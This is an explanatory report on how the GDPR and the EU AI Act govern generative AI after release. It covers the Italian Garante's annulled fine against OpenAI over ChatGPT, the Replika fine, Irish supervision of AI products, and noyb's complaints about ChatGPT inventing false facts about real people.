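# How the GDPR and the EU AI Act govern generative AI after release

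## The two laws and how a deployed system changes

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video in response to requests. Most of them use a large model, a network of numerical weights that a developer sets by training it on very large collections of data. After a system is released, its makers retrain it, rewrite its instructions and connect it to new sources, so a chatbot may answer the same question differently a few months later.

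Alignment means keeping a system's behaviour within what its makers, its users and the law require. In the European Union, two laws set some of these requirements for as long as a system is in use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations do with information about people. The AI Act governs the safety of AI models and systems and their effect on fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Both laws bind companies directly in every member state and can also apply to companies based elsewhere. For example, a Californian developer that offers a chatbot to people in Spain falls under the GDPR because it offers them a service, and under the AI Act because it puts a system on the Union market.

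### What each law protects

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. It defines "processing" broadly, to include collecting, storing, consulting, disclosing and erasing data. Although the regulation contains no rules written for AI, it can apply when a person's name appears in a training text, when a user types it into a chat, and when the chatbot includes it in an answer.

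Most of the GDPR's force comes from the principles in Article 5. An organisation must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It must collect the data for stated purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. It must collect no more data than it needs, keep them accurate and secure, and not hold them in identifiable form for longer than necessary. It must also be able to demonstrate that it follows these principles, a duty known as accountability. This duty is demanding for a system that keeps changing, because documentation of an earlier version proves little about the current one.

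Under the GDPR, processing personal data is lawful only on one of six legal bases, the best known of which is consent. Another, legitimate interests, allows processing without consent if it is necessary for a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not override. The GDPR bans the processing of special category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent.

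People can enforce much of this themselves. EU law gives them the right to learn what data an organisation holds about them and why, to receive a copy, to have errors corrected and, on certain grounds, to have the data erased. The organisation has one month to respond, and may take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous.

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act follows the model of the EU's safety rules for products such as lifts and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer checks its product against legal requirements before sale, documents the result, attaches the CE marking and monitors the product's performance afterwards. Public authorities inspect products on the market and can order unsafe ones withdrawn. The Act applies this method to software. Its stated purpose is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety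 and fundamental rights, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Individuals play a smaller part than under the GDPR. They may complain to an authority and obtain an explanation of certain decisions about them, as EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes, but the Act gives them no general right to have a system's output corrected.

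The AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged, with narrow exceptions, so a company that complies with one law does not automatically comply with the other. One exception is Article 4a of the Act, which allows companies to process special category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not work, nobody outside the company gets access, and they delete the data afterwards.

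Both laws set requirements on conduct and results, and neither requires a model to hold values. They require that personal data be accurate, that a hiring tool not discriminate, and that a human be able to oversee a sensitive system and step in. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, names bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as the risks behind the Act's strictest requirements. A company can address these risks by training the model differently, filtering its answers or putting a person in charge of the final decision. If a filter reliably stops a model's discriminatory answers, what the model would have produced without it is legally irrelevant.

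The Act comes closest to addressing a system's inner aims in its definition of an AI system, which uses the word "objectives". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish these objectives from the system's "intended purpose". Objectives are internal to the system. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents with few errors. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider offers the system, such as helping one department with certain tasks. The intended purpose largely determines which duties apply, and the provider sets it out in instructions and sales material.

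### Who bears the duties

A travel agency's website chatbot is one example of a deployed system. The agency rents access to a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which others can build into their own systems. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It then connects the model to its hotel descriptions and launches the chatbot under its own brand.

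Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The agency is therefore the provider of the chatbot, while the developer remains the provider of the model inside it. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. The agency is also a deployer, because it runs the chatbot to serve its customers. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. The agency decides to keep customers' chats to handle their bookings, so it is also the controller.

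Under the GDPR, the developer is a processor, with lighter duties than a controller, as long as it handles those chats only on the agency's behalf. If it decides to use them for its own purposes, such as training its next model, it becomes a controller for that use. The customer who asks the chatbot about hotels for a family holiday has no duties under either law, because both exempt purely personal activity.

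*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes six kinds of operator under the Act: providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and the authorised representatives of foreign providers. A company can move from one role to another. If a business puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use, it becomes that system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help the new one. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

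### The layers of the AI Act

The Act's requirements for a system depend mainly on its purpose. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, sorts systems into four levels of risk.

Prohibited practices are at the top, and the Commission counts nine of them. They include harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The ninth, in force since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent.

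The next layer is for high-risk systems, and a system can fall into it by two routes. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit. The second is through Annex I, which lists product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, govern its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. After release, the provider must carry out post-market monitoring, which means systematically collecting and reviewing evidence of how the system performs in use. It must also report serious incidents, which are events that cause one of the grave harms defined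 in the Act. If a system within an Annex III use poses no significant risk, its provider can avoid the full set of duties but must still document that assessment before release and register the system.

Transparency duties form the third layer. People must be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, reminded its members in 2026 that these duties already applied to many of them, although the high-risk rules had been delayed. Below this layer, the Act requires little except that providers and deployers help their staff understand AI.

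Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, however customers later use them. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, which are general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the Union, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic.

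The layers can apply together. The travel agency's chatbot is subject to transparency duties, and the model inside it may be subject to systemic-risk duties, which fall on the model's developer. If the agency began using the same chatbot to rank job applicants, the system would become high-risk even though its code had not changed.

### How behaviour changes after release

Replacing a model's weights is the most far-reaching change. The developer may train a new model from scratch or fine-tune the existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Either can change the model's tone, its accuracy and how often it refuses requests on every subject, including those the developer did not mean to affect. A business that accesses the model over the internet may start using the new weights without changing anything in its own systems.

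Changing the system prompt is faster because it requires no training. Someone edits a few lines of text, and the chatbot follows them in its next conversation. The travel agency could tell its chatbot within minutes to favour partner hotels, stop discussing refunds or adopt a jokier tone. The safeguards around a model are as easy to revise. The European Union's provisions on intimate images mention refusal training, prompt design, output controls, content filters and abuse detection. A provider can usually tighten or loosen all of these except refusal training without changing the weights.

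New tools and documents change what a system can do and what information it can use. Once the agency connects its chatbot to the reservation software, the chatbot can book hotels as well as describe them, and a wrong answer can then cost the customer money. Retrieved documents, which the system looks up and gives to the model with each question, can also introduce errors. If the agency loads an outdated price list, the chatbot will give wrong prices even though the model has not changed.

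A system with stored memory keeps notes from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones, so two customers who type the same words may receive different answers. A tester with a fresh account will miss problems that appear only after notes have accumulated for months.

Finally, a system's behaviour can change because different people start using it. A chatbot that the agency tested on adults planning holidays may attract teenagers looking for company, whose questions will lead to answers that no test covered. The provider's understanding of the risks is then out of date, even though the software has not changed.

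Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission interprets adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same input can produce a different result. It adds that the word "may" makes this feature optional, so a system with frozen weights is still an AI system. This interpretation is not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it suits present-day chatbots. Much of the change in these chatbots comes from people editing, retraining and reconnecting them, and little comes from the model learning by itself. Stored memory is a borderline case because it alters the response to a given question without changing the weights, but the Act applies whether or not this counts as adaptiveness.

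The two laws differ on when a change creates new duties. For high-risk systems, the AI Act's main test is substantial modification, a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The GDPR has no such threshold. Its principles apply to every use of personal data, whichever version of the software is running. A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose must inform people before it starts. It must also generally check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, unless it can rely on consent or a specific law. When the travel agency switches on memory, for example, it starts keeping personal data that it did not keep before. It needs a legal basis, a retention period and a way to delete the notes, even if the update creates no new duties under the AI Act.

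### The timetable and the fines

The GDPR has applied in full since May 2018. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. The main dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, as of December 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
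| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those model duties; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

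The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set the last two dates. Under the original Act, the rules for listed uses would have begun on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus took effect six days earlier, on 27 July. Legislators justified the delay on the grounds that the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission had wanted the start of the rules to depend on a later decision that standards and other compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates instead.

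On 19 November 2025 the Commission also proposed a separate Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other data laws. Unlike the AI Omnibus, which is law, it is still a proposal. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks the proposed changes in the GDPR's text.

Providers of older high-risk systems may also be exempt from the new requirements. If a provider lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep supplying that type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change in design after that date ends the exemption, and the full set of rules then applies. The exemption could last for years for a machine whose design is fixed at the factory, but a generative AI provider that keeps replacing the underlying model could lose it with a single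 update. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the exemption would otherwise cover them.

A company that sorts job applications with AI has no high-risk duties under the AI Act until December 2027, but the GDPR already applies to every applicant's data.

Both laws cap fines at a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act's ceiling is €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices. EdLaw's summary of the amended text puts it at €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. Providers of general-purpose models face a ceiling of €15 million or 3%, and can be fined only if they acted intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The GDPR's maximum is €20 million or 4%, which applies to breaches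 of its basic principles, according to *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, these percentages come to €700 million for a prohibited practice, €400 million for a breach of the GDPR's principles and €300 million for a breach of the duties on general-purpose models. The AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The Omnibus extended this lower cap to somewhat larger companies, except for prohibited practices.

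## ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 to 2026

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. Sixteen months later a court in Rome annulled the fine, holding that the Garante had lost the power to impose it. The court did not decide whether ChatGPT had complied with the GDPR. The case is still the fullest record of what a European regulator has demanded of a chatbot already in use, although no judge has confirmed that those demands were correct.

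### The breach and the emergency order

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no establishment, or stable place of business, in the European Union. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that users might also have seen other people's names and email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante learned of the breach from the press and opened an investigation, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine.

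The investigation soon went beyond the bug. On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order that temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and had not properly informed the people concerned. It also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although the service was meant for people over 13. In response, OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

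On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. It set a deadline of 30 April for seven of them, 15 May for a public information campaign and 31 May for a plan to verify users' ages. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. Most of the conditions concerned OpenAI's website, its registration process and its legal reasoning. None required OpenAI to withdraw or retrain the model.

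### What the Garante required of a chatbot in use

The most far-reaching finding concerned the legal basis for training. Article 6 of the GDPR requires such a basis, and Article 5(2) requires the controller to prove it has one. OpenAI had trained its models on public web pages, licensed material, and text from users and paid trainers. The Garante told it to stop relying on its contract with users as the basis for training on their data, and to choose either consent or legitimate interests. OpenAI chose legitimate interests, which gives people a right to object, so it had to offer an objection form to users and to people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data it had collected elsewhere.

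These changes applied only to the future. In its final decision, the Garante found that OpenAI had not proved it had identified a legal basis before training began. The impact assessment OpenAI submitted was dated 19 May 2023, and its first draft 24 February, almost three months after the launch. In the Garante's view, a company can correct its legal basis while a chatbot is running, but this does not remedy the earlier breach.

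The second finding concerned what people were told about the use of their data. Articles 12 and 13 require a controller to tell people clearly, when it collects their data, how it will use the data and what rights they have. Article 14 requires similar information when the data come from elsewhere. The Garante ordered OpenAI to publish a notice explaining the training and the logic of the service, to link to it where new users would see it before registering, and to show it to existing users the first time they logged in after the service returned. Showing the notice to existing users matters for any system that changes in use, because people who signed up under an old notice may never look at the new one.

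The Garante also ordered a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content it would approve in advance, because a website notice does not reach people who never visit the website. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, placed notices in two Italian dailies and published a web page. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand, and later said the company's further plans for newspapers and television fell below expectations. In its final decision, the Garante treated the failure to carry out the campaign as a separate infringement, since the GDPR allows authorities to fine a company for disobeying a corrective order.

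To protect minors, the Garante relied on Articles 24 and 25(1), which require a controller to take measures suited to the risks and to build data protection into its service. It asked OpenAI first for an age gate based on users' declared age, and then for a real age check by 30 September 2023. For the age gate, OpenAI required new users to enter a date of birth. Those under 13 could not open an account, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. A child could pass by entering a false date. In September OpenAI said an outside company, Yoti, would check identity documents or estimate age from a selfie, without passing the data to OpenAI. Yoti's estimates had an average error of 1.79 years, so the selfie check would be least reliable for children close to the age limit.

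The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March breach. Under Article 33, a controller must notify the competent authority of a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The notice must describe the breach, roughly how many people it affects, its likely consequences and the controller's response. A controller that does not yet know all this may send the information in stages. Controllers must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those they do not have to report.

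Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected, without undue delay and in plain language, if the breach is likely to put their rights at high risk. It need not do so if encryption made the data unreadable or if the controller has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, a public announcement is enough. Chatbot conversation titles can be more revealing than an email address, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages.

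### The fine and its suspension

The Garante adopted decision 755 on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The campaign order lapsed automatically while the case was pending. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision and released the guarantee.

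### Why the court annulled the decision

The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) deals only with OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority. Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the lead authority for cross-border processing is the data protection authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. Processing by a company with a single EU establishment also counts as cross-border if it substantially affects people in several member states. The lead authority must cooperate with the other authorities concerned and show them its draft decision. This arrangement, known as the one-stop shop, spares a company from facing a separate case in each country. A company without an EU establishment has no lead authority, and every national authority can act against it.

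OpenAI gained an EU establishment during the Italian investigation. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment, almost nine months before the Garante's decision.

The GDPR has no rule for cases in which a company sets up an EU establishment midway, so the court relied on Opinion 8/2019 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under the opinion, any pending case passes to the new lead authority, as long as no authority has adopted a final decision. The court acknowledged that the opinion is not binding but treated it as authoritative guidance. On this reading, the Garante had opened the case lawfully but should have handed it to the Irish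 authority in February 2024.

The Garante argued that the transfer rule covered only continuing infringements. It had sent Ireland the part of the case it considered continuing and kept the infringements it considered complete, such as the missed breach notice. The court replied that the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing infringements, which implies that it covers others too. It added that the authority in charge must be clear from the start. If competence depended on whether an infringement had ended, a judge would have to examine the merits before knowing which authority could bring the case.

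The Garante also argued that the rules in force when the infringements took place should decide which authority was competent. The court answered that the rules had not changed, but OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland. It noted that other national authorities investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland. It also found that none of the exceptions that let a national authority act on its own applied. These cover purely local cases, urgent provisional measures and cases that the lead authority declines. The court did not decide the other nine grounds, including those on training, information, age checks and the breach.

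### The dispute over the ruling

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and Monga argue that the court explained how Italy lost competence but not how Ireland could have gained it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and the infringements that the Garante kept were over before OpenAI's Irish establishment existed. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that the 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach had passed before OpenAI incorporated the Irish subsidiary. Christakis and Monga conclude that no authority may now be able to punish OpenAI for what it did around the launch.

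They illustrate the danger with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because its maker has no EU establishment. If the company set one up and had it recognised a month before the first fine, those authorities would lose all their pending cases against it. Other developers could do the same by launching from abroad, then setting up a European base if a fine seems likely.

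The best argument for the ruling is legal certainty. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by an Italian law firm, defends the date of the final decision as an objective test that any company or authority can apply. It also cites earlier judgments in which the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, linked the Garante's power to a company's presence in Italy. These precedents give the ruling only modest support. The Rome court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the case in January 2024, which would have been impossible if the Garante could never act without such a presence.

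The two sides disagree most sharply about what happens next. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged infringements, so that the file "merely changes hands". Christakis and Monga doubt that Ireland can do so for conduct that ended before February 2024. The opinion's wording supports the court because it transfers "any" pending proceeding, and a transfer makes little sense if the receiving authority cannot decide the case. But the Board chose the final decision as its cut-off partly to avoid cases in which no authority considers itself in charge. If Christakis and Monga are right about Ireland's powers, the judgment has created such a case. They suggest the Court of Justice of the European Union may need to settle the question.

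No appeal was publicly known by early December 2026, though one may have been filed. The Garante said in March that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had read the court's reasoning, which became public on 28 May. According to PPC Land, an appeal to the Court of Cassation was still possible on 4 June.

### The Replika fine

The ruling led some commentators to conclude that GDPR enforcement against generative AI had achieved nothing. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", but its text makes the narrower claim that no other authority has published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, from November 2022 to March 2023.

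The broader claim does not account for the Garante's decision on Replika, a chatbot made by the American company Luka that acts as a virtual friend or romantic partner. The Garante restricted Replika's processing of Italian users' data in February 2023, eight weeks before it did the same to ChatGPT. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million on grounds much like those in the OpenAI case. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy notice and did not check users' ages, although Luka said the service was closed to minors. The Garante also found that the age checks Luka had since added were still deficient, so its findings on age checks covered the running service as well as past conduct. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

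The Rome court's reasoning does not threaten the Replika fine in the same way, because Luka had no EU establishment to give it a lead authority. Under the court's test, an establishment set up after the final decision would come too late. Neither the Cross-Border Data Forum nor PPC Land mentions the fine or reports that a court has struck it down. The claim that no GDPR fine on generative AI has survived is therefore unproven and appears to be wrong, since it is accurate only for the launch of ChatGPT.

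The Garante also achieved more than a count of its fines suggests. Within weeks of the emergency order, OpenAI had published a new notice, let people opt out of training and introduced an age gate. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits these changes to the order and doubts that OpenAI would have made them voluntarily. OpenAI made them well before it was fined, and the annulment of the fine did not reverse them. In early 2025, the Garante used the same power to restrict the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek (Garante, 2026). Even where a lead authority exists, Article 66 allows another national authority to take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months.

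### Supervision by the Irish authority

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies, now including OpenAI. Much of its work on AI takes place outside formal investigations. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes a voluntary process in which the commission examines a product before launch and tries to influence its design. Companies submit briefings, risk assessments and descriptions of their safeguards, and the commission responds with recommendations. It can still open a formal inquiry or go to court.

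Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that it dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, and most of the engagements ended in recommendations. AI now accounts for a quarter of the authority's contacts with controllers, and 79% of those concern generative products, according to a deputy commissioner cited in Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary, lists 498 supervision engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, 57% of which the authority initiated.

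The most common weakness was poor transparency, which the Garante had also found in ChatGPT's privacy notice. According to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026), transparency problems featured in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions. Some companies had deliberately withheld information, for example because fraudsters who knew how a detection system worked might evade it. The authority holds that people must receive the information before processing starts, and that "no amount of post-processing transparency" makes up for its absence.

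The authority also criticises notices that are hard to find, that do not address users or that describe features people do not use. A chatbot's notice can easily develop the last fault, because each new tool or memory function may make it inaccurate. Companies' breach records are another weak point. Arthur Cox reports that the authority has begun checking whether organisations log every breach, including those they did not report, as Article 33 requires.

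The September report treats monitoring as a continuing task, and the Data Protection Commission's (DPC) recent work on AI agents is an example. Agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and users can connect them to their email and private messages. Several companies had planned to train models on what their agents or similar personalised tools found there, including messages from people who did not know that an agent was reading them. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, the DPC announced that these companies had committed not to do so. It considers such training a breach of the GDPR and has promised to check that the companies keep this commitment and to take further action if necessary.

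This approach can stop a practice before it harms anyone, whereas the Garante spent more than a year and a half on a fine that a court then annulled. But the Irish approach leaves outsiders less to examine, most evidence of its success comes from the authority itself, and a private recommendation sets no precedent for other companies. Critics doubt that Ireland will use its stronger powers when persuasion fails. PPC Land reports that, by the privacy organisation noyb's calculation, large technology firms have paid only 0.6% of the fines the Irish authority has imposed on them, with billions of euros still under appeal. The authority has occasionally gone further. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts. X agreed to stop, so that case also ended without a ruling on what the GDPR requires.

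## False statements about real people

The Vienna privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints about false information ChatGPT made up, one over a wrong birth date and the other over an invented murder. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has not yet decided either. The Garante's 2024 decision also found a breach of the GDPR's accuracy principle, as Chiara notes, but the Rome court annulled the entire decision, so the Irish authority will have to consider the question afresh.

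### The two complaints

On 29 April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him. When he asked OpenAI to stop this, it replied that it could not. OpenAI could filter answers to prompts containing his name, but the filter would have blocked everything else about him too. The complaint also alleged that OpenAI had not disclosed what data had led to the wrong date or where the data came from, although the GDPR entitles people to ask.

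The Austrian authority tried to settle the case in May 2024 and warned that it would otherwise send it to Ireland, according to *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's log of the proceedings. In June OpenAI answered Schrems's request for his data, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September the Austrian authority concluded that it was not solely responsible for the case. In the log's last entry, from January 2025, the Irish authority passed the case to a complaint-handling unit. *Artificial Intelligence*, noyb's overview of its cases, still listed the complaint as pending in autumn 2026, almost two and a half years after filing.

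The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The *Complaint* (2025), which noyb filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, points out that Holmen does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, and that the age gap in the story was close to the real one. Such correct details make an invention more believable and tie it to him rather than to a namesake. Holmen worries that some readers will think "there is no smoke without fire", according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

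noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also requested a temporary restriction on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. Holmen had already complained to OpenAI and received a template answer. OpenAI warns users that output "may not always be accurate", which noyb treats as an admission that the model cannot comply with the GDPR.

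noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Dublin office mostly handles sales and takes no real decisions about the model, so Norway could deal with the case itself. But according to noyb, the Irish authority had taken the lead by 30 June 2025. noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026.

### Accuracy, correction and erasure

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate given its purposes for processing them. People can enforce this through Articles 16 and 17. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Article 17 lets them have data erased on certain grounds, including that the controller no longer needs the data or processed them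 unlawfully. It has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.

These rules suit a database. If a bank has the wrong birth date for a customer, a clerk can correct it in the customer's record. Every later letter then uses the new date, and the clerk can prove that the old one is gone.

A language model has no field that stores a person's birth date. During training, the developer adjusts billions of weights so that the model gets better at predicting how a text continues. What it learns about one person is spread across weights that it also uses for everything else. When a user asks for a birth date, the model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the system picks one of the likelier ones. If the training text contained the date often enough, the right answer is by far the most probable. If it did not, a date is still likely to follow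 the words "was born on", so the model produces a plausible one, which can change when the user asks again.

A false statement may have no source that anyone could correct. Jansen stresses in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a hallucination, meaning a false statement the model invents, is new information and not a copy of an error in the training data. ChatGPT could produce the false story that Holmen killed his sons even if nobody had ever written it.

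Jansen, who works on privacy strategy at Volkswagen, also argues that whether a hallucination about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. By that test, a comic poem in which Holmen robs a bank would probably fall outside the GDPR, while ChatGPT's biography of him would fall within it. A false statement can still be personal data, because otherwise the right to correct inaccurate personal data would never apply.

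OpenAI has a better defence in the words "every reasonable step" and "having regard to the purposes". A chatbot produces text on request, its maker warns users about mistakes, and nobody knows how to build one that makes none. In a May 2024 report on ChatGPT, a task force of the European Data Protection Board accepted that warnings help users avoid misreading the output, but found them insufficient to satisfy the accuracy principle. It thought users were likely to take ChatGPT's output about people as fact, whether or not it was true.

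noyb, for its part, asks too much of OpenAI's warning. A duty to take reasonable steps leaves room for some errors, so admitting that errors occur does not prove a breach. The Irish authority will have to look at what OpenAI could reasonably have done before the error and what it did once Holmen reported it. On the second point, a template reply does not help OpenAI.

Developers can take some of the reasonable steps before training. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that developers collect personal data from reliable sources, record when they collected the data and validate the data before use. This reduces the number of errors a model copies from bad or outdated pages, but does little to prevent it from generating false stories that were not on any page.

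### What a developer can do about a false statement

The quickest remedy is a filter that checks the model's answers and stops those containing a given name or claim. The filter does not change the model's weights, so the model would produce the same sentence again if someone removed the filter. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had earlier falsely described as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose.

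A filter on a person's name stops the chatbot from discussing anyone who shares that name. It also blocks true statements, which was OpenAI's objection in Schrems's case. A filter on a single claim is narrower but easier to get around, because users can ask in another language or describe the person without naming him. Either kind can keep working when the model changes, as long as the developer adds it to each new version and product.

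Blocking a false statement falls short of correction under Article 16 of the GDPR because it does not provide a true one. It may still satisfy the accuracy principle if the false statement no longer reaches anyone. In April 2023 the Garante told OpenAI to let people have inaccurate data corrected or, if the technology did not allow this, erased. Whether a filter counts as erasure depends on whether the model itself contains the data, and European authorities disagree about that.

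Grounding also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model summarises retrieved documents and relies less on what it learned in training. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT after Holmen's conversation, and noyb concedes that the murder story may now be less likely to recur. Such a story could still appear if search is off, if the search finds nothing about a private person, or if the model misreads the results. Many news articles now mention Holmen alongside the murders to report that they never happened, and the model could wrongly summarise one of these articles as an accusation.

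Grounding has a clear advantage over the other remedies for accuracy, because people can correct a source and the chatbot can use the correction the same day. But it doesn't erase any data. noyb warned that the false claim might remain in OpenAI's data despite the update, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). The original conversation, at least, was still available when noyb filed its complaint. OpenAI can find and delete that conversation as it would any database entry, because it is ordinary stored text.

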